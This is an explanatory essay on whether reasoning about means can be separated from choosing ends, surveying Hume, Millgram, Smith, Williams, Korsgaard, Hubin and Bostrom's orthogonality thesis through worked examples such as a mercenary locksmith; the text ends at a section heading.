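# Can reasoning about means be separated from the choice of ends in a stable agent?

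## What does it mean to separate reasoning about means from the choice of ends?

People use practical reason to decide what to do and theoretical reason to decide what to believe. Philosophers have long divided practical reason into the tasks of finding ways to get what one wants and working out what is worth wanting. The Humean tradition, named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, holds that reason can do only the first. Its opponents, some of whom lived long before Hume, hold that reason also helps determine what people ultimately want, or that nobody can do one task well without doing the other.

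The dispute matters to ethics because, if reasoning serves only the wants people already have, someone whose wants are not served by morality can refuse to act morally without making an error of reasoning. It also matters for what kinds of agent could exist, where an agent is anything that acts for ends, whether a person or perhaps a machine. An agent that reasoned only about means might keep its ends forever, but its ends might also gradually change, or it might stop functioning as a coherent agent.

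### Means, ends and final ends

An end is what an agent aims to bring about, and a means is what the agent does to bring it about. In everyday speech, "means" often refers to tools or money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reserves the word for the actions, choices and intentions that make use of them, so turning a key is a means, but the key itself is not.

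Means serve ends in several ways. Flicking a switch causes the light to come on. Playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata, not a cause of it. Registering for a conference meets a condition for attending, and a vaccination prevents an illness that might have kept a pupil from finishing the school year. A means may also just make the end more likely.

Most ends are means to something further. A novelist registers for a conference to attend it, attends to meet a publisher, and wants a publisher so that people will read the book. A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake and not only because it leads to something else. It can also be a means, as when a person enjoys being healthy and also earns more because of it. A final end need not be important or permanent, and can be as minor as enjoying the taste of gin.

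Instrumental reason is the capacity to find and take suitable means to ends one already has. A person can find the means without taking them. For example, someone may intend to buy groceries today and believe that this requires getting on the bicycle now, yet form no intention of getting on it. This person violates the instrumental principle, the rule that one must take the necessary means to an end or give up the end. The shopper could also satisfy the rule by deciding to do without groceries.

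### Having a reason and being coherent

"What would it be rational for her to do?" can mean either what would make her attitudes and actions fit together or what she has reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war. He knows that pressing a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for the war, and he intends to press it. His desire, belief and intention fit together completely.

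Philosophers disagree about whether he has any reason to press the button. On a desire-based theory, reasons for action come from what the agent most wants, so he has reason to press it and ought to. On a value-based theory, they come from what is valuable whether or not anyone wants it, so presumably he ought not to press it. Both sides can agree that he is coherent, so his coherence cannot settle their disagreement.

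The gap also appears when the agent's ends aren't terrible. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin, and mixes himself a drink from it. His attitudes cohere, but he has no reason to drink it, because it contains petrol. A desire-based theorist who bases reasons on the agent's actual circumstances will agree.

Structural coherence is about how an agent's attitudes fit together, whatever their individual merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) traces the modern debate about it in part to Stephen Darwall's 1983 book *Impartial Reason*, and adapts an example of his. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that using a cleaver is the most violent way, but does not intend to use one. Jo is plainly irrational. Darwall located the fault in the combination of attitudes, which Jo could fix by giving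 up the intention to kill Jay, and drew no conclusion from it about what Jo has reason to do. If the fault were instead that Jo ignored a strong reason to use the cleaver, created by the intention to kill, then people could give themselves strong reasons for atrocities just by adopting atrocious ends.

People can therefore judge whether someone's attitudes are coherent without judging her ends. Suppose a student intends to go to medical school, believes she must sit the entrance exam to get in, and does not intend to sit it. Her friends may disagree about whether medicine would suit her, and may know nothing about her chances or finances. They can still agree that she has to give up the goal, revise the belief, or decide to sit the exam.

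Some philosophers doubt that coherence is a separate subject from responsiveness to reasons. They propose that being incoherent is simply having a set of attitudes of which at least one must lack adequate support from reasons, whatever the circumstances. Critics reply that attitudes can clash even when a person's reasons permit each of them. Suppose her reasons permit but don't require a trip to the supermarket, and so permit but don't require getting on her bicycle. It is then acceptable for her to intend the trip, and acceptable for her not to intend to get on the bicycle, but the combination is incoherent if she believes she must cycle to get there. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) conclude in *Which Reasons?* that structural rationality cannot be identified with responsiveness to reasons of any kind. Even on the reductive proposal, incoherence remains a distinct kind of failure, because most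 poorly supported attitudes don't conflict with the agent's other attitudes.

### Four claims and one locksmith

Talk of separating means from ends runs together at least four claims:

1. Distinctness: beliefs and desires are different kinds of mental state.
2. Instrumentalism: reason can criticise an agent's means but never its final ends.
3. Orthogonality: more or less any level of skill can go with more or less any final end.
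4. Compartmentalisation: one agent can keep its technical reasoning and its moral judgement apart, so that neither affects the other.

Each step in this list needs its own argument. The first claim, that wanting something is different from believing it, is widely accepted, but it does not establish the last, that a firm can train its staff in technique without changing their consciences.

Suppose a locksmith opens doors for anyone who pays and never asks whose door it is. She wants a comfortable old age for its own sake, and the fees are her means to it.

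Beliefs and wants differ in what happens when they don't match the world. Suppose a woman believes that the lock in front of her has five pins. When she finds a sixth, she drops the belief. She also wants savings, and when she finds her account empty, she still wants them and looks for work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* draws this contrast between beliefs and intentions, and compares an intention to an architect's blueprint rather than a sketch of a finished building. If the building doesn't match the sketch, the sketch is wrong, but if it doesn't match the blueprint, the builders have more to do.

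The Humean theory of motivation adds that action needs both a belief and a desire, and that no belief moves anyone by itself. If this is true, discovering that her customer is a burglar will not stop the locksmith unless she also has a relevant desire, such as a wish to stay out of prison. Someone can accept distinctness but reject this further claim. Many philosophers hold that reflection on what it would be good to do can give a person a new motive that does not derive from any desire they already had.

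According to **instrumentalism**, only a person's means are open to rational criticism, not her ultimate ends. A colleague may tell the locksmith that drilling is quicker than picking, that this customer's cheques bounce, or that at her present rates she will never afford the old age she has in mind. These are all criticisms of means. If she answers that she simply wants a comfortable old age, then on this view the colleague has no rational criticism left to make, though he may still dislike her for wanting it.

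In *Some Remarks about Rationality*, the philosopher Max Black attributed this view to Bertrand Russell, who confined reason to choosing the right means, and raised two difficulties for it. The first is that Hitler, given his ends, would count as eminently rational. An instrumentalist can accept this and call Hitler rational but evil, as Black foresaw. The second is that someone might buy tickets for two flights that leave at the same moment for different places. The traveller has chosen the right means to each end but cannot achieve both. Anyone who faults the traveller for this is criticising the ends, if only for being incompatible, and Black thought the view then lost its simplicity.

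The sociologist Max Weber drew a similar line between instrumentally rational action, in which people calculate how best to attain their ends, and value-rational action, which they perform because they believe it is worthwhile whatever the outcome. The social critic Max Horkheimer (1947) complained in *Eclipse of Reason* that modern thought had reduced reason to fitting means to purposes taken for granted, so it could no longer help people judge whether a goal was desirable in itself.

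Even if desires are distinct from beliefs, instrumentalism does not follow without a further premise. Fear is also distinct from belief, yet fear of something a person knows to be harmless can be criticized as unfitting. Desires may be similar, in which case the locksmith's longing for comfort could be quite unlike a belief and still be a mistake. To rule this out, an instrumentalist could add, for instance, that only states capable of being true or false can be contrary to reason, but the example of fear is a reason to doubt that premise.

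**Orthogonality.** In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its usual wording. The thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it is, where "intelligence" means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. It implies, for example, that at any level of skill with locks, there could be someone who opens doors for the highest bidder, someone who opens them only for owners who have lost their keys, and someone who cares only about counting the pins.

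Instrumentalism is about which criticisms of an agent succeed, while orthogonality is about which agents are possible, so one can accept the first and doubt the second. Perhaps no final end can be rationally criticized, but some minds cannot hold certain ends. Bostrom accepts some limits of this kind: a very simple system might lack the memory for complicated ends, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. Someone with stronger doubts could claim that nobody masters the hardest locks without coming to love locks. If true, that would be a fact about learning that limits which agents are possible, but it wouldn't show that anyone's ends are irrational.

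An agent could also plan well while having a strange preference. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man might still be a superb planner. Bostrom's thesis also doesn't depend on the Humean theory of motivation. Even if some beliefs could motivate an agent without a desire, a strong enough standing desire might override them.

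**Compartmentalisation.** Outside work, the locksmith is scrupulous. She returns excess change, and would call the police if she saw a stranger picking her neighbour's lock. At work she does not consider whose door she is opening. Alasdair MacIntyre's *Social Structures and their Threats to Moral Agency* (1999) describes a social form of this condition, in which each sphere of life has its own norms about which considerations count. He encountered a mild case among American power-company executives, who answered much the same questions differently as executives than as parents or citizens.

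Orthogonality does not imply that an agent can live like this, because it compares different possible agents, each of which might be undivided. A second locksmith, just as skilled, might care about her neighbours. Her values direct her attention as she works, so she notices that the name on the letterbox is not the customer's and that the customer keeps looking at the street. The mercenary locksmith may be no more divided than she is, if greed directs attention in the same way. The two would fit the orthogonality thesis well, even though neither separates reasoning about means from ends. Conversely, someone may believe that many people set their consciences aside at work, and still doubt that every possible end could be combined with every level of skill.

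### Four tests of stability

Whether an agent with a division of this kind would be stable depends on what has to stay the same, and there are four requirements one might set.

An agent has reflective stability if, given the chance to change its own ends or its way of deciding, it would choose not to. Suppose the locksmith is offered a drug that will make her indifferent to her old age and passionate about opera. If she judges the offer by what she wants now, she has a reason to refuse it, because after taking the drug she would spend the savings. Bostrom argues more generally that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final ends if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them. He also allows exceptions. For example, an agent might make keeping its commitments a final end because otherwise nobody would trust it enough to do business with it.

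An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices carry out its earlier plans. On Monday the locksmith resolves to bank half of every fee, but on Friday, with the cash in her hand, she spends the half she meant to save. She may have wanted the same retirement all week and would still have refused the drug, so an agent can have reflectively stable ends and still be dynamically inconsistent. An agent can also change course without being inconsistent. If the bank collapses on Wednesday, the locksmith can keep the money somewhere else, because a good plan made on Monday would already have allowed for that.

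Another test is whether the agent keeps acting sensibly as it learns. Changing means is the easy part. When electronic locks arrive, the locksmith puts away her picks and takes a course, and Bostrom expects any intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely in this way. It is harder when she learns something that unsettles the end. She had pictured a comfortable old age as a quiet house, and then finds that quiet is what her retired friends complain about most. It is not obvious whether she now needs a better means to the old end or a better idea of what the end was. Black noticed something similar in chess, where a player who analyses a position often comes away with a different view of the problem. An agent that guarded its ends against every revision might find it difficult to keep acting sensibly through such discoveries, however well it did with the drug.

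The remaining question is whether the agent's standards survive changes of role or training. The locksmith might join the police, leave for a debt collector, and later retrain on safes. MacIntyre names two virtues that bear on such moves, integrity (being the same kind of person in different social settings) and constancy (pursuing the same goods over long stretches of time). Both limit how far a person will adapt. A locksmith who has scruples only at home takes nothing but her skill from one employer to the next. But if her one standard, at home and at work, is to do whatever someone will pay for, she can easily keep it in every job, and that is no evidence that the standard is a good one.

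## What did Hume claim, and what do Humeans claim now?

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to refute the old picture of a virtuous person as someone whose reason has defeated his passions. He promised to prove that reason alone can never move the will, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He used "passion" to mean any desire, aversion or emotion, including mild ones, and "reason" to mean the capacity to discover truth and falsehood.

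Hume's opponents gave reason a large role in morality. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, singles out Samuel Clarke and William Wollaston. Clarke thought that reason perceives unchanging truths about right conduct and that these truths themselves create obligations. Wollaston thought that actions make assertions, so a wrong action is in effect a false statement.

### Why reason alone cannot move the will

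Hume recognised two kinds of reasoning. Demonstration traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and probable reasoning discovers matters of fact, especially causes and effects. He thought it obvious that demonstration never moves anyone to act by itself, since it concerns ideas and the will concerns real things. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. The arithmetic matters to him only because it improves his judgement about causes and effects.

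Causal reasoning changes what people do. Someone who expects pain from a thing feels an aversion to it, and the aversion spreads to whatever he believes will cause the pain. A man who dreads toothache will want to see a dentist once he believes the dentist can prevent it, and will stop wanting to if he learns that the dentist is a fraud. In Hume's view, reasoning only directs an impulse the man already had. If he cared nothing about toothache or dentists, learning that dentists can prevent toothache would not change what he wants.

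Hume inferred that reason cannot resist a passion either. He argued that only a contrary impulse can resist an impulse, and that if reason could supply one, it could also move the will on its own, which he had just denied. On this view, when an angry man stops himself from hitting someone, another passion is restraining him. Hume wrote in this passage that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

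The argument is weakest at its first step. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning will say that it is a further kind of reasoning, which ends in decisions instead of beliefs, and Hume's two-part list leaves it out. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian critic, makes a similar complaint. The case of the indifferent man doesn't fill the gap. It shows that knowledge of causes doesn't motivate someone who doesn't care about the effects, but it doesn't show that no other kind of thought can motivate him. Even the dread of toothache starts from the belief that something will hurt. Hume has to add that this belief produces aversion only because people are naturally repelled by pain. An opponent can ask why people could not also be naturally repelled by acts they believe are wrong, and, if they are, why reason should get no credit for that aversion.

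### Why passions cannot contradict reason

Hume also offered an argument that does not depend on what moves people. A belief represents something and is false when it does not match what it represents. To be contrary to reason is to be false in this way. A passion represents nothing, so it cannot be false, and reason cannot contradict it. Hume called a passion "an original existence" and said that being angry no more refers to anything than being thirsty or over five feet tall does.

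People do seem to be angry about things, however. Suppose a woman is angry that her brother has sold their mother's house. Hume would separate her anger from her judgement that he sold it, and only the judgement would be true or false. He uses this distinction to explain why people call passions unreasonable, which he allows in two cases. A passion may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when someone hears the cat and fears a burglar. Or a person may be wrong about causes and effects, and so choose means that will not achieve his end. In both cases the fault strictly belongs to the judgement, and the passion usually disappears when the judgement is corrected. Hume says that his longing for a fruit ceases once someone convinces him that it does not taste as good as he thought.

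If there is no false judgement, there is nothing for reason to correct. Hume therefore wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. His next example is a man who accepts total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, so the remark is not a defence of selfishness, though people often quote it as one. Hume recommended neither preference. He based moral judgement on feeling, so he could condemn a man who would let the world be destroyed to save his finger as strongly as anyone, provided he did not accuse him of an error of reasoning.

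Hume added a case closer to ordinary life, in which someone knowingly prefers his own lesser good to his greater one, and held that this isn't contrary to reason either. He therefore disagrees with anyone who thinks reason requires prudence, the pursuit of one's own greater good. His example is still consistent with the view that reason requires only that people satisfy their strongest desires, because the man in it desires the lesser good more.

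Hume still had to explain why the struggle between reason and passion feels so real. He answered that some passions, such as benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and a general wish for good things, are calm and often guide people without disturbing them. Because reasoning is calm too, people mistake these passions for reason. Strength of mind, on this account, is the dominance of calm passions over violent ones. When a man furious at an insult remembers his children and walks away, a calm passion has overcome his anger.

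This is a plausible account of many such struggles, but it makes the theory hard to test by introspection. Hume says that people know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel, and his opponents would also expect reason to make someone walk away.

### Did Hume believe in reasoning about means?

Philosophers today use "Humean" more or less as a synonym for "instrumentalist". Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argued that Hume was not an instrumentalist. Instrumentalists accept that we can reason about means, and think it irrational to work out the means to an end and then refuse to take them. On Millgram's reading, Hume thinks that there is no practical reasoning at all, even about means.

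Millgram asks what conclusion would make Hume's arguments valid. If all reasoning is either mathematical or factual, and neither kind ends in a decision, then no reasoning ends in a decision. If reason concerns only truth and falsehood, and passions are neither true nor false, then reason cannot endorse a desire for the end or a desire for the means.

Defenders of the usual reading stress that Hume said reason *alone* produces no action, and they take him to mean that practical reasoning needs a desire to start from. Millgram replies that nearly all reasoning needs premises, so needing a desire would not set practical reasoning apart. His reading also has some support later in the *Treatise*, where Hume says that false judgements make the accompanying passions unreasonable only in a "figurative and improper way of speaking".

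In Millgram's example, he wants a persimmon, realises that there is one on top of the refrigerator, and has no competing desire, but still forms no desire or intention to fetch it. On his reading of Hume, he has made no mistake, because no rule of reason requires his wants to respond to such information. Human wants generally do respond to it, and evolution may explain why.

Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, defended the traditional reading of Hume. She counts practical reasoning as instrumental if reason's only practical function is to identify the means to an agent's ends, while something else fixes the ends. She relies most on the passage about how aversions spread along causal connections, where Hume says that our actions vary as our reasoning varies. She also cites his discussion of animals, where he says that human beings, "in adapting means to ends, are guided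 by reason and design". He concludes that animals are too. Radcliffe notes that a means is insufficient when it lacks something necessary to the end, which brings one of Hume's two kinds of unreasonable passion, the kind based on choosing insufficient means, close to Kant's rule about necessary means.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Radcliffe denies that an instrumentalist must accept a Kantian command to take the means. If reason counts as practical whenever it guides people to what they want, Hume was an instrumentalist, and the animals passage is good evidence of it. But Millgram saw that this definition is too broad. If reasoning is practical whenever it influences action, means–end reasoning is not the only practical kind, because Hume thought that other reasoning also changes what people feel and do. In sympathy, for example, someone infers that a friend is grieving and begins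 to grieve.

Hume's account does not make it irrational to refuse the known means to one's end. The shopper who intends to buy groceries but not to get on her bicycle has no false belief about what exists or about what causes what, so neither of Hume's two kinds of unreasonableness covers her. Millgram's reading is the better one on this point, because Hume's section contains a theory of how beliefs about means redirect desire, but no instrumental principle. This does not mean Hume thought people incapable of guiding themselves. Mason points out that practical reason, in a broad sense, is just the capacity to reflect on what to do and act accordingly, and few would deny that people have it. Dorsey, in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, rejects both the sceptical reading and the view that Hume tied reasons to motivation, and finds the passages cited for the latter inconclusive.

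Millgram also suggests how Hume arrived at so strange a position. The *Treatise* describes thoughts as something like mental pictures, which get their content by resembling what they are copied from. Two pictures with the same content can differ only in vividness. Hume already used degrees of vividness to tell memory from belief and belief from fancy, so he couldn't also use them to distinguish desires. A more vivid belief that there is cake is a firmer belief, not a desire for cake. He therefore had to make desires a different kind of thing, without content, which meant that reasoning could not operate on them, since it can operate only on things with content.

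Hume withdrew the claim about vividness in an appendix to the *Treatise*, and his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* does sound instrumentalist. In the *Enquiry*, a man says he exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. If Millgram is right, modern Humeans cannot use the arguments in the *Treatise*, because almost nobody now accepts the theory of thought behind them.

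### Smith's argument from direction of fit

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Michael Smith (1987) replaced the view that desires are blank feelings with one on which they have contents, as beliefs do. On his view, desires differ from beliefs in their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to make the world match it. Smith explained this difference by what each state tends to do. If someone perceives that the window is shut, her belief that it is open tends to go away, but her desire that it be open tends to remain and to dispose her to open it.

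The argument for the Humean theory of motivation then runs as follows. To explain an action by the agent's reason for it is to say what goal she had. Having a goal means being in a state that the world must be made to fit, and such a state is a desire. So every action done for a reason involves a desire and a belief about how the action will help satisfy it.

Some critics answer that one state could have both directions of fit. Suppose a nurse judges that he ought to stay with a frightened patient. The judgement would go away if he discovered that the patient was asleep, as a belief would, but it also gets him to stay. A state couldn't tend both to vanish and to persist when someone perceives that the same thing is false, but the nurse's state responds to evidence about whether he *ought* to stay and disposes him to make it true that he *does* stay. Smith answered that the judgement and the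 motivation must be separate states, since a person can always have one without the other. A depressed nurse, for example, might keep the judgement and lose all inclination to act on it. Smith's critics can reply that depression might simply stop a single state from having its normal effect.

Smith's definition also has a problem. If "perceives that the window is shut" means that she accepts that it is shut, Smith has used something very like belief to define belief. If it means only that the window looks shut, the difficulty is that many beliefs survive contrary perceptions. People still believe that a stick is straight when it looks bent in water. Alex Gregory's *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) instead proposes a normative account of the difference between belief and desire, roughly that a mismatch with the world is a fault in a belief but not in a desire. This may well be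 a better account, but it is less clear how it could prove anything about what causes people to act.

Even if Smith's argument works, it shows only that a desire is present whenever someone acts for a reason. An opponent can accept this and still think that reflection on what is worth doing can create new desires. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit credited Smith with clarifying the debate but denied that he had identified its central issue or settled it in the Humeans' favour. Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Smith himself calls the Humean view a "dogma".

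### Reasons that start from what an agent already cares about

Smith's argument concerns the motives that explain action. Bernard Williams, in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), asked when a person has a reason to act. He answered that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from her existing motivations could move her to do it. In Williams's example, the man who mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to drink it, because his deliberation depends on a false belief.

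Williams argued that reasons must be able to explain actions, so if something is a reason for a person to act, it must be possible for her to act for that reason. If she lacks the motive now, she must be able to acquire it by deliberating correctly. But May reports that Williams is commonly read as denying that this can happen where "there is no motivation for the agent to deliberate from". His example was Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story, whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his forefathers were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought that if nothing Owen cares about would lead him, on reflection, to enlist, the family's claim about his reasons was false, or perhaps only a way of bullying him.

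For Williams, a person's motivations include loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things as well as desires. Deliberation is also much more than a search for means, so his theory is not instrumentalism, though it is easily mistaken for it. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to decide what would count as one, and someone with too many plans can look for an order in which to carry them out. Imagination can also change what people want, as when a woman set on moving to the country pictures a wet February day there and no longer wants to go, or discovers a new desire. Williams therefore allowed that reflection can change a person's ends, as long as it starts from something the person already cares about. He saw no reason to expect that all rational people would end up caring about the same things if they reflected long enough.

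The desire-based theory of reasons is simpler, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it two forms. Both say that people have reason to do just what would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole. In the subjective form, what would best satisfy those desires depends on what people believe about their circumstances, while in the objective form it depends on the actual circumstances. Both forms allow some of a person's intentions to be criticized. If a man most wants to be healthy but intends out of habit to have a cigarette, then on this theory he should not light it, even though lighting it fits his intention to smoke.

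Derek Parfit rejected all desire-based theories of reasons. He argued that any chain of desire-based reasons begins with a desire that the agent has no such reason to have, and that this desire cannot give her reasons for anything else. Hull quotes and disputes this argument in *Empirical and Rational Normativity*, objecting that chains of justification have to begin somewhere, and that Euclid's axioms support his theorems although nothing in his system supports the axioms. This is enough to show that something unsupported can still support other things, but it does not show that desires are suited to be starting points. A desire-based theorist still has to explain why caring about something should give one a reason to pursue it.

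### Does explaining action by desires settle what reasons there are?

Hull finds two claims in Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions. The first, about explanation, is that beliefs and desires cause action and desires supply all the motivation. The second, about justification, is that only desires can ground moral distinctions. Many philosophers accept something like the first claim and reject the second. Smith is one of them, since he defends a form of moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason.

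Hubbs (2015), in *On Humean Explanation and Practical Normativity*, argues that it is incoherent to accept the Humean account of how action is explained while rejecting a Humean account of what there is reason to do. His key premise is that every anti-Humean theory of reasons rests on a generic description of ideal rationality. A generic statement describes what things of a kind characteristically do, as "wolves hunt in packs" does, and a solitary wolf doesn't refute it. Suppose an anti-Humean says that rational agents help people in need because they see that those people need help. This is an explanation of why such agents act, and it mentions no desire. If all action comes from desires and beliefs, the explanation is wrong, and the theory of reasons built on it fails too.

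An anti-Humean who accepts Humean explanation can reply that rational agents want to help people in need, and that this desire, together with a belief about who needs help, explains what they do. Hubbs can then ask why they have the desire. If they have it because they have seen that helping is worthwhile, a belief has produced a desire without relying on an earlier one. A strict Humean, who thinks that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one, must reject that answer, and Hubbs has a strong case against this strict view. But Smith's argument from direction of fit supports only the weaker claim that a desire must be present when someone acts, wherever that desire came from. A philosopher who accepts only this weaker claim can also hold that some reasons do not depend on desire.

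Hubbs's conclusion would also be awkward for Humeans. In *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, Neil Sinhababu answers a worry of Korsgaard's: if people always do what they expect to satisfy their desires best, and rationality consists in doing so, nobody can ever act irrationally. He distinguishes a desire's force at the moment, which explains what someone does, from its standing strength, which determines what it would be rational to do. The smell of frying bacon can therefore lead a man to break a diet that he cares about more. This allows for irrational action, but only by separating the explanation of an act from the standard for judging it, even within a Humean theory.

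Donald Hubin, himself a Humean, makes a similar point in *What's Special about Humeanism*. People sometimes feel no inclination to do what they have most reason to do, so a Humean can say at most that they would feel it *insofar as they were rational*. Parfit, whose account of reasons is quite different, could say exactly the same.

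## Can the rule of taking the means to one's ends stand on its own?

If Millgram reads Hume correctly, Hume had no instrumental principle. Most modern Humeans want one. They think reason requires people to take the known means to any end they keep, and requires nothing else. Korsgaard (1997) argued against this view in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, claiming that anyone who accepts the instrumental principle must also accept some principle about which ends to have. The paper's abstract calls the view that the instrumental principle is the only requirement of practical reason "incoherent".

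### From taking means to choosing ends

Korsgaard's argument begins with what it takes for a rule to guide anyone. In a lecture, *The Myth of Egoism* (1999), she describes a woman who adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar because she thinks it is vodka. The woman has made a factual mistake, but her will is not at fault. If every failure to take the means to an end were a mistake of this kind, the instrumental principle would only describe what people do once they have the facts. "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would mean only that you would go if you understood what the visit would do for you.

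Her argument runs as follows:

1. A requirement of reason can guide an agent only if the agent could break it.
2. If an agent's end is simply whatever it pursues, no agent can ever break the instrumental principle.
3. So having an end must be a commitment, which differs from wanting something and which the agent might fail to carry through.
4. An agent can make such a commitment only by accepting some norm for adopting ends.
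5. So the instrumental principle cannot be the only norm of practical reason.

Korsgaard's argument depends mostly on the step from commitment to a norm for ends. She imagines someone who has taken on a project and now faces distractions and his own weakness. To keep going, he needs a reason he can give himself, and "I wanted this yesterday" is not good enough. He has to regard his own decision as having made the end worth pursuing. Korsgaard describes this, in Kant's language, as giving oneself a law, and she traces moral requirements to the same source. Sylvan's *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to her later work the view that the instrumental principle is merely one aspect of a categorical requirement, one that applies whatever a person happens to want.

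She also gives a shorter argument for the conclusion, which *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* quotes and disputes. If the principle is that having a reason to pursue an end gives you a reason to take the means, it gives nobody a reason for anything until something else supplies reasons for ends. The principle could instead be that if you are going to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means. But then a reason follows from a mere fact about what you will do, which a follower of Hume, of all people, should not accept.

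Even if all this is right, it does not settle which ends reason requires. In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard allows that egoism may be coherent if it rests on a substantive view of what is good for a person, though egoists cannot defend it on their usual grounds. An instrumentalist who lost the argument would have to accept some norm for ends, but not necessarily a moral one.

### Can people fail their own ends?

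The claim that a rule must be breakable needs a small correction. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, considers a volunteer in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, where the electric shocks were fake. A volunteer who refuses to press the button because he won't harm an innocent person is following a norm, even though he couldn't have broken it by pressing the button. Hubin thinks the problem with an empty rule is that someone has fitted it to the conduct it supposedly governs. His example is the king in *The Little Prince*, who promises to command a sunset, then consults an almanac and chooses the time when the sun will set anyway.

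The repaired premise still rules out any theory that defines people's ends by their behaviour, such as the doctrine that a person's preferences just are her choices or dispositions to choose. Korsgaard attributes a similar view to Hume. Hubin doubts that Hume held it, because Hume says people sometimes choose means insufficient for their ends, which could not happen if their behaviour defined their ends.

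Humeans can reject the behaviourist picture and say that a person's ends depend on her long-standing dispositions to work for certain things, take pleasure in them, and regret missing them. These dispositions can persist through an afternoon in which she doesn't act on them. Hubin gives the example of Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother but repeatedly says things that start quarrels, though she neither wants nor pursues a quarrel. A Humean can tell Amelia that her conduct doesn't serve her ends.

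Hubin adds a case in which Amelia seeks harmony with her mother, believing that this will eventually improve their relationship, when only standing up to her mother would. What Amelia pursues differs from what she ultimately wants, but as in the vinegar and vodka case, her error is about what will work. The quarrelsome remarks are the better example if Amelia knows where they lead, because she then fails by her own standards, and a Humean can explain how she breaks the rule without appealing to any norm for ends.

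However, a disposition alone does not give someone a reason to act. Warren Quinn imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he saw that was off, and could not see how this gave him any reason to do so. Hubin agrees, since people are also disposed to fall asleep in department meetings, and nobody concludes that they value it. A Humean who appeals to dispositions must mean the richer pattern involved in valuing something.

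Korsgaard anticipated this reply. She argued that if what Amelia really wants differs from what she is about to do, the Humean has to say that she *ought* to pursue what she really wants, and that "ought" is not about means. Hubin answers that Humeans already believe this, so they add nothing by repeating it. But he does distinguish two claims that are often treated as one under the name "instrumentalism": that reasons pass from ends to means, which hardly anyone disputes, and that reasons begin in what the agent wants or values. The second claim is not about means, so strictly speaking Korsgaard is right that the Humean theory contains more than a rule about means.

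Hubin denies that the extra part needs its own justification, and he borrows an explanation from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A society's law is valid because it passes the tests in a basic rule that people there accept. The basic rule is neither valid nor invalid, and asking whether it is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is correct. Hubin says that, similarly, an action is rationally advisable for someone if it stands in the right relation to her final ends, and the ends themselves are neither advisable nor inadvisable.

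This answers the charge of incoherence, but it makes the instrumental "ought" rather modest. Hubin would urge committed Nazis to act against what he counts as their reasons. A person can know that something is the law and not care, and it is not obvious why she couldn't be just as indifferent to what is rationally advisable. Hubin replies that she stands in a special relation to this standard because it comes from her own values.

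### Commitment without approval

Many of Korsgaard's critics accept that having an end involves more than wanting it. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay supposes that he values world peace and believes that the only means to it is to slaughter half the world's population. He may despair of peace, but he need not stop valuing it. If he *intended* to bring peace about, he would have to take that means or give up the intention.

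Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, accepts this too, and denies that commitment requires approval. He imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books. He doesn't think this is best, and may not see anything good in it. It is still his resolution, and he could fail to carry it out, say by overlooking the cookbooks in the kitchen.

Korsgaard considers a "heroic existentialist", who sees nothing independently good in his end but treats his own choice as a reason to pursue it. Wallace thinks the agent need not even treat his choice as a reason. As the agent carries the books to the fire, he can tell himself that he has resolved to do this without supposing that the resolution makes it a good idea.

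He explains the possibility by contrasting intention with belief. Saying "It is true, but I don't believe it" is paradoxical, because believing something commits a person to its truth. But people often say "I really ought to do this, but I'm going to do that instead," and sometimes mean it, without any paradox.

Wallace concedes that intentions that go against the agent's own judgment make a poor basis for long-term plans. Someone who thinks he ought to spend next Saturday on admissions files can hardly plan around an intention to watch the game, since he hopes he won't act on it. The difficulty disappears over shorter periods. A man may go out for a bottle of rum even though he thinks he shouldn't, and keep driving after finding the first shop closed and the second out of stock. This refutes the claim that every commitment to an end needs a norm in its favour. Korsgaard could instead make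 the weaker claim that an agent with long-term projects must approve of some of them, but that claim is about a certain sort of life and no longer follows from what it is to have an end.

### The murderer's plan

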